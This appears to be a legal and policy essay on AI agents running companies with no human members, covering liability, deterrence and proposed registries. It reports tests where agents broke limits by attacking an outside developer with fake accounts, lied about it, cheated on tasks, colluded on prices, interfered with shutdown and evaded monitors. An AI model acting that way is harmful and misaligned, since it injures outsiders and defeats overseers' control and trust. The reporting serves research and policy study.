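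Someone who merely assisted the agent is harder to convict. Aiding a crime normally requires someone else to have committed one, and software cannot be guilty of a crime. Contour could be guilty, but companies usually commit crimes through human employees. Prosecutors would do better to charge the helper with a separate offense, such as selling stolen passwords or lying to a bank.

A company without human controllers has nobody to imprison, but a court can take its money and a state can end its existence. LoPucki's description of such companies as "harder to catch and impossible to punish" is therefore slightly too strong. For Omar, a conviction matters mainly because the judge can order the guilty person to repay what he lost. If that person is a helper with few assets, Omar would still not recover most of it.

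The table shows Omar's prospects, assuming that Contour made the two payments described above. The amounts are illustrative, and the last column contains predictions.

| Who might pay | What is settled | What would probably happen |
|---|---|---|
| Contour | A company owes its own debts | Omar wins but collects about $5,000 |
| The second company, for the transfer | Creditors can undo gifts that leave a company insolvent | He recovers up to $25,000 if the money is still there |
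| The second company, for the rest | States disagree about enterprise liability | It pays only if it has other assets and the court accepts the theory |
| A human who secretly controls Contour | New York allows piercing against an "equitable owner" who misused the company | Nobody fits if the agent really runs it |
| Ruth, as owner in substance | Owners do not owe a company's debts merely for being owners | The claim fails if she kept no control and took no money |
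| Ruth, for negligence | People answer for their own carelessness | This is his best claim against a known person, but foreseeability and the financial nature of the loss are serious obstacles |
| The developer | Makers of defective products pay for injuries and property damage | It can afford $2 million, but the defect would be hard to prove |
| A convicted helper | Courts can order offenders to repay victims | This requires someone who knew about the crime and has money |

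## How AI agents behave when tested in business and online tasks

Omar's case assumed that an AI agent could run Contour LLC alone for a year and that it would break into a stranger's servers to get better data. Tests from 2025 and 2026 make both assumptions more plausible than they may sound, though researchers have studied the second much more closely.

### A simulated year in business

The best-known test of business ability is Vending-Bench, created by Andon Labs, the startup behind Andon Market. The second version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, puts an agent in charge of a simulated vending machine business for a simulated year. The agent manages stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom are hostile. A model's score is its average over five runs. Each run is long enough that an agent that loses track of its plans will do badly.

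In mid-2026 Andon Labs had three AI agents compete at running simulated vending machine businesses. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the agents ran on Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, and could email one another under pseudonyms. They began coordinating prices after learning that their machines would share a busy San Francisco street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a price floor and before long was undercutting it. Claude Opus 5 came first, with an average balance of $11,182.

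Opus 5 reached $11,182 dishonestly. According to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026), it broke 11 agreements, far more than its rivals, and told suppliers about better offers that did not exist. It also ignored complaints that should have led to refunds and put threats in business emails. Retail Systems calls the $11,182 a profit, not a balance, but the two would differ only by the agent's starting money.

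Price-fixing between competitors is a crime in the United States, so a real company whose agent agreed to it could face prosecution. The broken agreements are evidence of dishonesty, but customers usually gain when somebody undercuts a cartel. The withheld refunds are more worrying for anyone dealing with a memberless company, because each customer would lose too little to justify a lawsuit.

Futurism describes an earlier contest in which Claude organized a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Claude also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied having done so months later. But Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*, a short summary of the lab's work, says that GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in a competitive version of the test without deceiving anyone.

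These results show that agents can pursue a business goal for a long time, but not that they can run a company unaided. In the simulation, the agent is given a ready-made business and doesn't have to open a bank account or answer a lawsuit. Luna's real shop was losing money in September even with human help. However, a memberless company would only have to cover its costs, since it has no owner expecting a return.

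### Fake accounts in a hacking test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw agents behave much worse toward outsiders. It was running hacking challenges, in which an agent must retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately gave the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters.

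XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that seven models made 122 test attempts, and that in 10 of them agents took 19 actions on the real internet that went beyond the test's limits. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found that Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs.

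In the worst run, Mythos 5 failed to solve the challenge by permitted means and turned to a program on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The program's developer had no connection to the test. Mythos 5 got past the site's sign-up checks, submitted malicious code and used fake accounts to press for its approval. After reviewers objected, it called the problem an "honest mistake" and pretended to fix it while trying to add the malicious code again. The developer never accepted the code, and the agent stopped only when it reached the run's length limit. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

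This behavior was partly due to the test itself. XenoSpectrum reports that the instructions for some challenges mistakenly prohibited the intended solution. In 7 of 10 runs with those instructions, Mythos 5 tried the prohibited solution anyway. A business could easily create the same conflict by giving an agent a sales target that it cannot reach honestly.

Mythos 5 had described the developer as a simulated character. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested whether this mistake explained the attack (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). They replayed the run without internet access, starting just before the agent submitted the code, and added up to 16 statements to its notes indicating that the developer was a real, uninvolved person. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. When the researchers asked it separately, it usually answered that attacking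 would harm a real person.

The researchers then added a section to the notes telling Mythos 5 not to attack, but it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The direct prohibition worked far better than evidence of harm, but not well enough to rely on in a company that nobody supervises.

The agent's reasons for thinking the developer was simulated were often very poor. In 12 percent of its answers, it cited the year 2026 as a sign of a simulation, although the year really was 2026. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported carrying on. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect it arose because training rewarded models for finishing tasks, but concede that their evidence for this cause is indirect.

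They also built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see whether other models would attack outsiders, and ran each challenge several times.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
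| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The low rates are less reassuring in light of the last column. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack, but mostly because it expected the attack to fail, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might go ahead. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because most of its runs hit a limit on text length before finishing.

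### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Hacking challenges invite agents to hack, but the security startup Gray Swan tests them on something closer to office work. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheated across 25 scenarios. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), the scenarios use 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times.

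Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In Faisal's example, an agent had to free up space in several teams' shared storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent. Google's models ranged from 8.0 percent for Gemini 4 Neon to 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 percent. A founder's choice of model could therefore greatly affect how often a company's agent cheats.

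Even the lowest rate, 0.8 percent, would add up in a company that runs continuously. If every task independently carried that risk, an agent would have about a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks. The true rate for routine work is probably lower, since Gray Swan chose situations in which an agent could cheat.

Earlier models had done worse than GPT-6.2 Astra on a different test. In July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* says that all five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, cheated, with GPT-5.4 doing so at a rate of 14.1 percent. Some models took shortcuts, and others did things the rules expressly prohibited.

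### Money, identities and shutdown

An agent operating beyond its users' control would need money, computing power and accounts in somebody's name. In 2025, UK AISI built RepliBench, a set of tests for these abilities, which appears in *Updates on AISI's work*. The five models tested could do many of the separate steps, including renting computing power, but struggled with identity checks and with keeping copies of themselves running. Those models are now well behind the best ones, so their failures are weak evidence that current models would fail too. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes self-replication among the five dangers it assesses.

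In newer simulated challenges by Järviniemi and colleagues, Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 54 of 200 runs (27 percent), but tried to deliver malicious code in only 8 percent. An invented person may be enough to open an account on a website, but not to pass a bank's identity check. An agent could also use a real person's name, as Mona did.

None of these tests or incidents shows an AI agent forming a company, or using one, to escape oversight. Manfred's Ohio LLC is the closest case, but its developer publicized it. The lack of such a case is weak evidence that agents wouldn't do this. Vending-Bench gives the agent a business at the start, and AISI's challenges reward breaking into a network, so an agent in either test had little use for a new company.

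In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research gave OpenAI's o3 a series of math problems and warned that the computer would shut down before it finished them. In 7 of 100 runs, o3 interfered with the shutdown despite instructions to allow it. Souly, Kirk and colleagues had a more encouraging result in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). They tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed case.

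### How well tests predict conduct elsewhere

UK AISI wrote in November 2025 that tests for misalignment "are still nascent". It explained that such tests must establish whether a model will misbehave when it has the chance, which is much harder than measuring what it can do.

Before the July incident, Anthropic had rated Mythos 5's behavior as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, but in AISI's later scenarios, Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in 60 percent of runs and Opus 4.8 in 8 percent. The text limit explains some of that gap, but probably not most of it. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about how a model will behave on more serious ones. That seems right, but good behavior in one set of tests is a much less reliable sign of good behavior in another.

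Models can also recognize a test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 percent of its runs, while the newer Anthropic models, which attacked far less, suspected this much more often. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to the improvement, whereas AISI cannot rule out that the newer models behaved well because they suspected a test. If that was the reason, the zero result for Opus 5.5 may not hold in a real business.

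GPT-6 Astra's 32 percent could also overstate what it would do to real people, because in 89 percent of runs it stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues still count those attacks as failures, because they broke the task's limits whether or not the victims were real. They also point out that models sometimes make this claim during real work, and OpenAI found it in 0.76 percent of its internal traffic.

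Records of real incidents give a very different impression from the July test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. The instructions told the agents they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, many from training and testing, and found no other case as severe.

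Anthropic's four cases in 481 million and AISI's nine in 43 are hard to compare. In most of the transcripts Anthropic scanned, the agent had no way to reach outsiders, and AISI's nine runs include less serious actions. Some incidents may also have gone unnoticed. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems would probably have missed an attack by Mythos 5, because the agent described the attack as legitimate in its reasoning.

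Like the agents in the July test, Contour's agent would have internet access, long tasks and no human approving each step. But nobody would have told it to hack anything, and its developer's safety filters would normally be on, unless Ruth had chosen a model she could run without them. The July test therefore shows that an attack like the one on Omar is possible, but 9 in 43 is not a sensible estimate of how often a map seller's agent would attempt one.

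## Whether a company makes a misaligned agent harder to contain

Contour's agent didn't need a company to break into Omar's servers, since any agent with internet access and enough skill could have done the same. Comparing Contour's agent with an identical agent that controls no company makes it clearer what Contour adds.

### The same agent with and without a company

LoPucki imagines a program that encrypts people's files and demands a ransom. It can commit the crime and collect the bitcoin without a company, but he thinks it would then struggle to spend the money. It couldn't lease a building, open a bank account or sue a supplier that cheated it. A fake human identity would help only until somebody exposed it, and business partners eventually expect to meet the person they deal with. Forming a company, by contrast, is legal, and the company can send a different employee to every meeting.

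LoPucki is right about the advantage of using a company but underestimates the alternatives. An agent could pay a person to sign in their own name and do what it asks, or it could deal only in digital currency.

| What the agent wants | With a memberless company | Without a company |
|---|---|---|
| A bank account | Hard to open truthfully, but easier to keep if the founder opened it | A front can open one, and digital currency needs no bank |
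| Enforceable contracts | The company can enforce them | Only a front can enforce them |
| Hired labor | The company can employ people | A front can employ them, and some freelancers accept digital currency |
| Computing power | The company can rent it | A front can rent it, and some providers accept digital currency |
| Standing in court | The company can sue through a lawyer | Only a front can sue |
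| Property that outlasts one copy of the software | The company keeps it | Any copy with the key can spend digital currency, but a front's property belongs to the front |

A human front can therefore supply nearly everything a company can, but an agent has good reason not to trust one. The front legally owns the money and can keep it, and the agent has no right to sue. The front can also die, lose interest or talk to the police. An agent with a memberless company doesn't need a front. The company's employees can still steal from it, but it can sue them.

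A company also outlasts any particular copy of the agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that an agent can create lasting copies of itself with no registration and no record of the legal authority each one acts under. If a cloud provider deletes the copy that ran Contour, the company still owns its money, and the next copy can spend it. The company's persistence also helps Omar, who can sue Contour without working out which copy attacked him. *How to Count AIs* bases its proposed corporate form partly on this lasting identity.

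Companies also have constitutional rights, including some protection against unreasonable searches and the right to spend money on political campaigns. Hoel (2026) warns in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* that an AI running a company would in effect inherit these rights and could give money to super PACs, the American political groups that accept unlimited donations. An agent could use such donations to oppose a law that would shut it down. The protection against searches probably matters less, since the police would usually need a warrant to search a rented server anyway.

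In return, the state gets a registered name, an address for legal papers and perhaps some money to freeze. These make the agent easier to pursue than an anonymous program, but only if it uses the company for whatever it does wrong. The agent could sell maps through Contour and break into servers from an account that nobody can connect to Contour. A registered company therefore helps more with unpaid bills and broken contracts than with the crimes that make a misaligned agent dangerous.

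### What a company with $50,000 has to lose

The economist Steven Shavell set out the theory of judgment-proof wrongdoers in 1986. People who can't pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to be careful or to buy insurance. In its simplest form, the theory predicts that a wrongdoer who cares only about money will hold back when

*g* < *p* × min(*D*, *A*)

where *g* is the gain from the wrong, *p* is the chance of getting caught, *D* is the penalty and *A* is the wrongdoer's assets. The smaller of *D* and *A* matters because a court can't collect money that isn't there.

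Suppose Contour's agent can make $100,000 by stealing map data. The penalty is $2 million and the chance of getting caught is 50 percent. A firm able to pay would expect to lose $1 million (0.5 × $2 million), so it would leave the data alone. Contour has only $50,000 to lose, so its expected loss is $25,000 and the theft is worthwhile. Raising the penalty to $20 million wouldn't change that, and neither would certain detection, because Contour would still lose only $50,000.

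This assumes that the agent puts the $100,000 where no court can reach it. If the money is still in Contour's account, a court can take $150,000 and the expected loss rises to $75,000. That is still too little to deter the theft, but better policing would help, because the expected loss exceeds the $100,000 gain once the chance of detection passes two-thirds.

Prison changes the calculation for a company with a human manager. Let *q* be the chance that the manager goes to prison and *J* the sum the manager would pay to avoid it. The manager holds back when

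*g* < *p* × min(*D*, *A*) + *q* × *J*

This treats the company's money as the manager's own. If *q* is 20 percent and *J* is $500,000, prison adds $100,000 to the expected loss.

| Who considers the theft | Expected loss | Deterred from a $100,000 gain? |
|---|---|---|
| A firm that can pay $2 million | $1,000,000 | Yes |
| Contour, with the gain out of reach | $25,000 | No |
| Contour, with the gain still in its account | $75,000 | No |
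| A similar company with $250,000 it cannot move | $125,000 | Yes |
| A $50,000 company whose human manager risks prison | $125,000 | Yes |

The fourth row shows why a capital requirement could work. With a 50 percent chance of detection, any company holding more than $200,000 that it couldn't move would lose money on average by stealing the data.

But splitting a business into several companies weakens such a requirement. AI entities cost almost nothing to create, according to the abstract of a paper by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). Owners can therefore divide a business among many of them, each with very little money. Ten companies with $50,000 each have as much capital as one with $500,000, but each risks only its own $50,000. An agent in charge of a memberless company could do the same without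 an owner.

Zucca also warns that many such companies may run on the same model, so one defect could make all of them cause harm at once. Insurance works badly for losses like that because it relies on most customers not claiming in the same year. Capital rules can also miss the problem. Zucca's example is the regulatory standard that an insurer should have a 99.5 percent chance of staying solvent. If a shared defect would cause a disaster once in 500 years, such a rule might not require any capital for it, and a company that prevented the defect would get almost no credit.

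### Agents that want something other than money

The formula assumes a wrongdoer who weighs gains against losses and cares only about money. A misaligned agent may have other goals. If it needs money to buy computing power for a goal years away, it has much the same reason as a greedy business to protect its assets. But the threat of losing the other $10,000 would do little to deter an agent that needs $40,000 once and has no use for money afterward.

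LoPucki goes further and argues that an agent can be deterred only from particular ways of pursuing its goals, not from the goals themselves. He cites the roboticist Murray Shanahan's example of an AI rewarded for making widgets, whose best plan might be to commission a factory and then destroy itself. No fine or threat of deletion would deter such an AI. But the law seldom needs to change anyone's goals. If a license costs less than a theft and the resulting lawsuit, an agent seeking map data has a reason to buy the license. Deterring particular methods works as long as the agent has a legal method that is effective enough.

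Current agents may not make this calculation. When Mythos 5 attacked an outside developer in testing, even strong evidence that the developer was real did not stop it, while an instruction not to attack usually did. An agent like that may respond more to its training and instructions than to the size of a fine. The formula predicts how a careful, self-interested planner would behave. Agents may behave more like one as they improve, but nobody has tested whether changing Contour's assets or penalties would change what its agent does.

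### LoPucki and Bayern on the missing human

LoPucki thinks a company without human controllers is more dangerous because it can be more ruthless, is harder to deter, and is easier to copy. Almost any human controller would refuse to do some things, but a program without sympathy could choose any method that worked. Human controllers also have friends and relatives who may object, and they risk their own lives in a bombing or a coup. LoPucki expects companies run by software to be most successful in crime, where these differences help them most.

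A founder can supply the harmful goal. LoPucki lists several reasons to set up such a company, including terrorism, benefits for the founder or someone else, influence on the world, curiosity, and escape from liability. Some founders might want software to carry out their wishes after death, including wishes that inheritance law would not allow. In 2018 LoPucki thought a machine able to run a complex business might cost $500,000 to $1 million, plus programming. Founders today can rent a far more capable model and pay only for what they use, so cost is a much weaker obstacle than he assumed.

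Bayern, whom LoPucki quotes, saw "few systematic downsides" to memberless companies and wanted people to be free to experiment with them. He mainly argued that these companies let software do very little that it could not already do with the help of one willing human or company. He thought legislation would be too slow and refusing to recognize the companies would be too restrictive. The benefits he saw included cheaper services with no owner to pay.

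LoPucki compares the memberless company with a business that a human controls, while Bayern compares it with one whose human owner leaves the software unsupervised. Bayern has a point about that kind of business, because an owner who never reads the accounts won't restrain a ruthless agent, and courts have seldom held passive owners liable for a company's debts.

Even a passive owner can intervene, though. If the police call, the owner can fire the agent, hand over the passwords and explain who set up the business. A memberless company has nobody with the power to do this unless a court appoints someone. The difference would rarely matter in a well-behaved business, but it matters when an agent has to be contained. LoPucki therefore has the better argument about dangerous agents, while Bayern is right that banning memberless companies would leave many poorly supervised agents in business.

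The benefits Bayern describes also don't depend on removing every human, since a conventional nonprofit could provide most of them. Chesterman argues that AI systems can take part in commerce without legal personality, and that giving them a liability shield would let humans use them to avoid liability. Engineers who built a system to act independently could then deny having any control over it.

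### Companies that copy themselves

An agent can copy itself and form a company for each copy, whereas a human who wants ten companies has to run all ten or find other people to help. LoPucki wrote in 2018 that forming a company could take as little as an hour and cost as little as $70, although the one-hour service he cites, in Delaware, cost $1,000. Bayern compares legal personhood to fire because anyone who has it can pass it on, so a company controlled by one program could set up companies for other programs.

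LoPucki describes several uses for copies of an agent besides moving a company abroad. The agent could keep companies in three places, so that if a court seized one, the agent would still have two. Copies might cooperate without communicating, because each could predict what the others would do by examining its own code. This is less certain for today's agents, because they can respond differently to the same situation.

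He also suggests copying as a hedge against new laws. Suppose ten jurisdictions each have a 90 percent chance of passing a ban. If an agent had a company in each, one would survive on average. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, if the ten decisions are independent. They probably aren't, because a scandal that led one legislature to act would influence the others.

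In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) make copying central to their case against what they call machine corporations. They see these companies as a step toward a "rights monster", in which AI systems use each right they gain to win more until humans lose control. According to Markovic, they argue that a machine corporation can break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine. A human-run competitor must also consider the chance that someone goes to prison. The formula above gives the same result and implies that honest competitors could lose business to companies that nobody can imprison.

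Hoel and Aguirre also expect prosecutors to have trouble proving intent. The evidence would be in records of the agent's reasoning, which could run to millions or billions of documents. Software can search these records, as Anthropic's scan of its transcripts showed, so volume alone may not be a serious obstacle. A better reason for concern is that some developers are training models to reason in forms that humans find hard to read. Even readable records may mislead investigators if the agent describes an attack as legitimate.

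*Human Indignity* (2018) suggests an extreme use of copying, in which a company creates a "suicidal corporation" to break the law on its behalf and then cease to exist. Creditors could try to recover any money the disposable company had paid its creator. They would have much less to recover if the disposable company had instead destroyed a competitor's records, because the creator would benefit without receiving a payment. A plaintiff would also have to prove that the two companies were working together.

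However, a group with $500,000 does not gain more money by copying its software and forming a hundred companies. Each company may also need a registered agent, annual filings and a bank account. The filings are cheap, but the bank accounts are harder to get because a bank must identify a human manager for each company. The group can avoid banks for some of its business by using digital currency. A regulator could also look for things the companies share, such as a formation firm, a cloud provider or the model itself.

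The risk that AI systems would gradually gain too many rights is harder to assess, because it depends on what legislatures and courts decide later. Companies have gained many rights over the past few centuries without gaining the vote, so one right does not automatically lead to the next. Hoel replies that an AI is much easier to mistake for a person than a company is, and that an AI can argue for its own rights. Those are good reasons for caution, but they apply even to AI systems that don't control companies.

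### Whether something to lose would make agents safer

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that AI systems should have the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for injuries. They mean systems that can make long-term plans, have at least moderate power and have goals that conflict with ours. They think such systems will be more dangerous if the law gives them no rights.

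Salib and Goldstein start with the developer, which owns the AI. If the AI's goals match the developer's by 40 percent and a replacement's would match by 80 percent, the developer has a strong reason to switch the AI off or retrain it. The AI can't achieve its goals once that happens, so it has a reason to resist, and its resistance gives humans more reason to act quickly. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, even though both would prefer peace.

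The numbers in this example are invented. In each cell, the first number is the outcome's value to humans and the second is its value to the AI.

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Humans attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI does not attack, humans get a payoff of 4 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If the AI attacks, humans get 1 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. The AI faces the same payoffs, so both attack and get 1 each.

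Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening to punish a misaligned AI doesn't help, because it already expects humans to switch it off. Promising never to switch it off doesn't work well either, because humans could break the promise as AI systems became more capable, and a right not to be switched off would harm humans about as much as it helped the AI.

Trade is different because both sides gain. Humans might provide computing power, for example, and the AI might provide a cure for a cancer. If years of trade add 5 to each side's payoff for keeping the peace, the top-left cell becomes 8, 8. Attacking a peaceful partner still yields 4, so neither side has a reason to start a fight. Salib and Goldstein expect trade to remain worthwhile even if AI surpasses humans at everything, since an AI might still pay humans to do less valuable work and save its own time for more valuable work.

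Even with trade, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking, because it gets 1 instead of 0. Trade therefore makes peace stable only if each side trusts the other to keep it. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that conflict could still arise in many ways, and that no court could enforce a treaty between humans and AI after one had destroyed the other. Their model is a theoretical argument about future systems, and nobody has shown that an actual agent becomes more peaceful when it owns something.

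A memberless company would give an agent the use of roughly these rights, but it wouldn't protect the agent from its developer. If Contour rents its model, the developer can still suspend it. If Ruth gave Contour its own copy of a model, the developer would lose control over that copy. Humans would then have one less way to stop the agent, and all they would get in return is a small fund they could threaten to take.

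Salib and Goldstein's best point about deterrence still applies. A penalty can deter an AI only if the AI has something to lose, such as wealth or plans. Suppose Contour has $50,000 in savings and expects $300,000 in future profit from selling maps, and the state will close it if it is caught stealing data. Getting caught would then cost it $350,000. At a 50 percent chance of detection, the expected loss is $175,000, which is more than the $100,000 gain, so Contour would have a reason not to steal the data even though its savings are small.

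But that works only if closing the company ends the business. If the agent can form another company for $70 and keep selling maps, it loses little more than the $50,000. Cheap, anonymous replacement companies therefore undermine the peaceful trade that Salib and Goldstein hope for. Their proposal depends on the law recognizing the same AI from one deal to the next, and most US states don't record who controls a company. Letting agents have companies under those conditions would give them the benefits of trade without much of the restraint.

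### Switching off the agent or closing the company

Software can act much faster than a court. Wyoming's secretary of state must give sixty days' notice before declaring a company defunct, and the order to shut Ooki DAO's website came more than a year after the founders handed over the software. A judge can act sooner in an emergency, but somebody first has to notice the harm, connect it to the company and hire a lawyer.

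Turning off the model or its computing can be much quicker. How quickly depends on where the agent runs:

- If Contour rents a model from its developer, the developer can cut off the account within minutes, usually without a court order.
- If the agent runs a downloadable model on rented servers, the cloud provider can suspend them, but a copy elsewhere will keep running.
- If it runs on hardware that nobody can find, there is no switch to use, and freezing the company's bank account may be the best remaining option.

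A provider has to notice an attack before it can stop it, and noticing can take longer than switching the agent off. An agent that does ordinary work most of the time will look like any other customer.

Owning a company could slow this process a little. Contour has a contract with its cloud provider and could sue for breach or ask a judge to restore its service, which an agent without a company could not do. In Hoel and Aguirre's scenario, a group of companies would file many such challenges at once. Contour would probably lose, because cloud contracts commonly allow a provider to suspend customers that attack other people's systems. But a provider that feared a lawsuit might still hesitate to suspend it.

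The law is unlikely to forbid the off-switch. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, argue that US law would allow a mandatory off-switch even for future AI systems with the same basic rights as humans. They prefer a suspension that saves the system's state, because officials can reverse it if they turn out to be wrong. For the same reason, a judge might be more willing to order one before a full hearing. An agent that merely controls a company has a much weaker claim against being switched off. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* points out that states create companies and may lawfully dissolve them.

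Dissolving Contour and switching off the agent solve different problems. The agent would keep running after Contour was dissolved. If the agent were switched off instead, Contour would still have its money, its debts and an operating agreement that requires it to follow a program that is no longer running. Omar would need the agent switched off to prevent another attack, and a receiver in charge of Contour's money to get paid.

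It also matters whether the AI agent is stopped before Omar sues. His lawsuit would go to Contour's registered agent, who would forward it to the company, where only the AI agent would read it. If the AI agent is still running when the papers arrive, it will have time to move the money.

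## Proposed rules to keep a responsible person behind every company

Contour LLC could keep trading without any humans because nobody had to replace Ruth when she left. The simplest reform would be to close any company in that position. Other proposals would require a human in charge, register the agents themselves, or make sure there is enough money to compensate people like Omar.

### Closing companies that have no members

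A legislature could defeat Bayern's argument by adding the 90-day rule to the list of provisions that an operating agreement may not change. States could probably apply this change to existing companies too, since the rights they grant to a company are "extinguishable", as *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* puts it. Delaware's draft law on AICs is stricter, with no grace period.

These rules would have little effect on honest businesses. A family might need more than 90 days to settle the estate of an LLC's last member, so the rules could let a judge extend the period. Lawyers could still keep shelf companies as long as those companies did no business.

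Enforcement would take more work, because no state office finds out when a member withdraws. A legislature could make every LLC confirm in its annual filing that it has a member, and let unpaid creditors ask a court to close one that doesn't. Omar could then ask for a receiver on that ground alone. If an agent filed a false confirmation, the state would have another reason to close the company, but there might be nobody to prosecute.

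The amendment wouldn't affect two companies that own each other, because each has a member. To close that gap, the law would have to require that ownership be traced to a human, with exceptions for nonprofits, public bodies and companies with publicly traded shares. A founder could also form the company in any state that had not amended its law. The change is still worth making because it has almost no drawbacks and removes the best legal argument for a company that nobody owns, but it does nothing about an owner who signs the papers and never looks at the business.

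### A human with real control

According to Markovic, Hoel and Aguirre propose a rule for any company that is formed in a jurisdiction or does business there. Each company would need at least one named human who really controls it and answers for its actions, and owning it on paper would not be enough. A filing office could collect the name, but a regulator or a court would have to decide whether the control was real, probably after something had gone wrong.

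In an abstract that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Sidney on Who Can Stop the Machine?* (2026), Arthur Sidney argues that a human's presence does not establish control. He says the responsible person must receive the relevant information, have authority over the function in question, have the practical and technical means to intervene, and keep all three as systems and suppliers change. Ruth would pass this test if she read regular reports and could suspend the agent herself, but not if the agent had moved to a new cloud provider and her password no longer worked. A regulator could check by asking her to suspend the agent within the hour.

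Under the rule, an owner who already runs the business would only have to add a name to a form. Someone who owned twenty agent-run shops and didn't want to oversee them would have to hire a supervisor, which is the rule's purpose.

Hoel and Aguirre concede that they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human. Making that human personally liable would not solve the problem. Suppose a company has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $2 million loss, and offers $2,000 a year to anyone who will answer for it. Someone with $2 million in assets should refuse, because their expected loss would be $20,000 a year, but someone with $5,000 in savings would have an expected loss of only $50. The offer would attract people with little to lose, who couldn't pay Omar either.

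Prison might deter such people better. Prosecutors would struggle to prove that a stand-in knew about a break-in, but they could more easily prove that the stand-in had sworn to control an agent they could not switch off. A legislature could also limit how many companies one person may answer for. Nominees like those LoPucki found, who each held more than 4,000 directorships, would lose most of their business, but an agent could keep recruiting new people.

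Hoel and Aguirre also want to ban AI reasoning that people cannot read, and to make developers of opaque agents bear more of the liability. Those rules would apply to the developer, so they could help even if the company's owner had lost control of the agent. They would make it easier to reconstruct the attack on Omar, but not to prevent it.

### Registering the agents

A company register can identify Contour but not the agent that runs it. Hoel and Aguirre therefore support a national registry in which each agent has an ID that, like a car's license plate, can be traced to a human supervisor.

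*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes three levels of registration for AI agents. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration adds legal protections, with limited liability as the incentive to sign up and veil piercing as the backstop. Full registration requires a contract that sets out how to resolve disputes and a surety bond, under which a guarantor promises to pay claims up to a fixed amount. Werbach expects the registry to give insurers the information they need to cover agents, and thinks the resulting market could sustain itself without a government mandate.

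*Law at the Speed of AI* describes a registry that would link each AI system to one or more identified legal persons and also let the responsible party revoke an agent's authority, a feature it calls a "legal kill switch". Contour is itself a legal person, so it could be listed without any human being named. To identify a human, the registry would have to require that at least one of the legal persons listed be a human.

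A registry adds little when the responsible party is already known. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI was both the developer and the user, so everyone knew whom to blame, and California sued in November. Pearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* addresses harder cases, in which nobody can usefully trace an agent to an accountable human or institution. The person who released the agent may have died, may live in North Korea, or may have started a chain of agents too long to follow. A registry would be most useful for these agents, but they are also the least likely to be registered.

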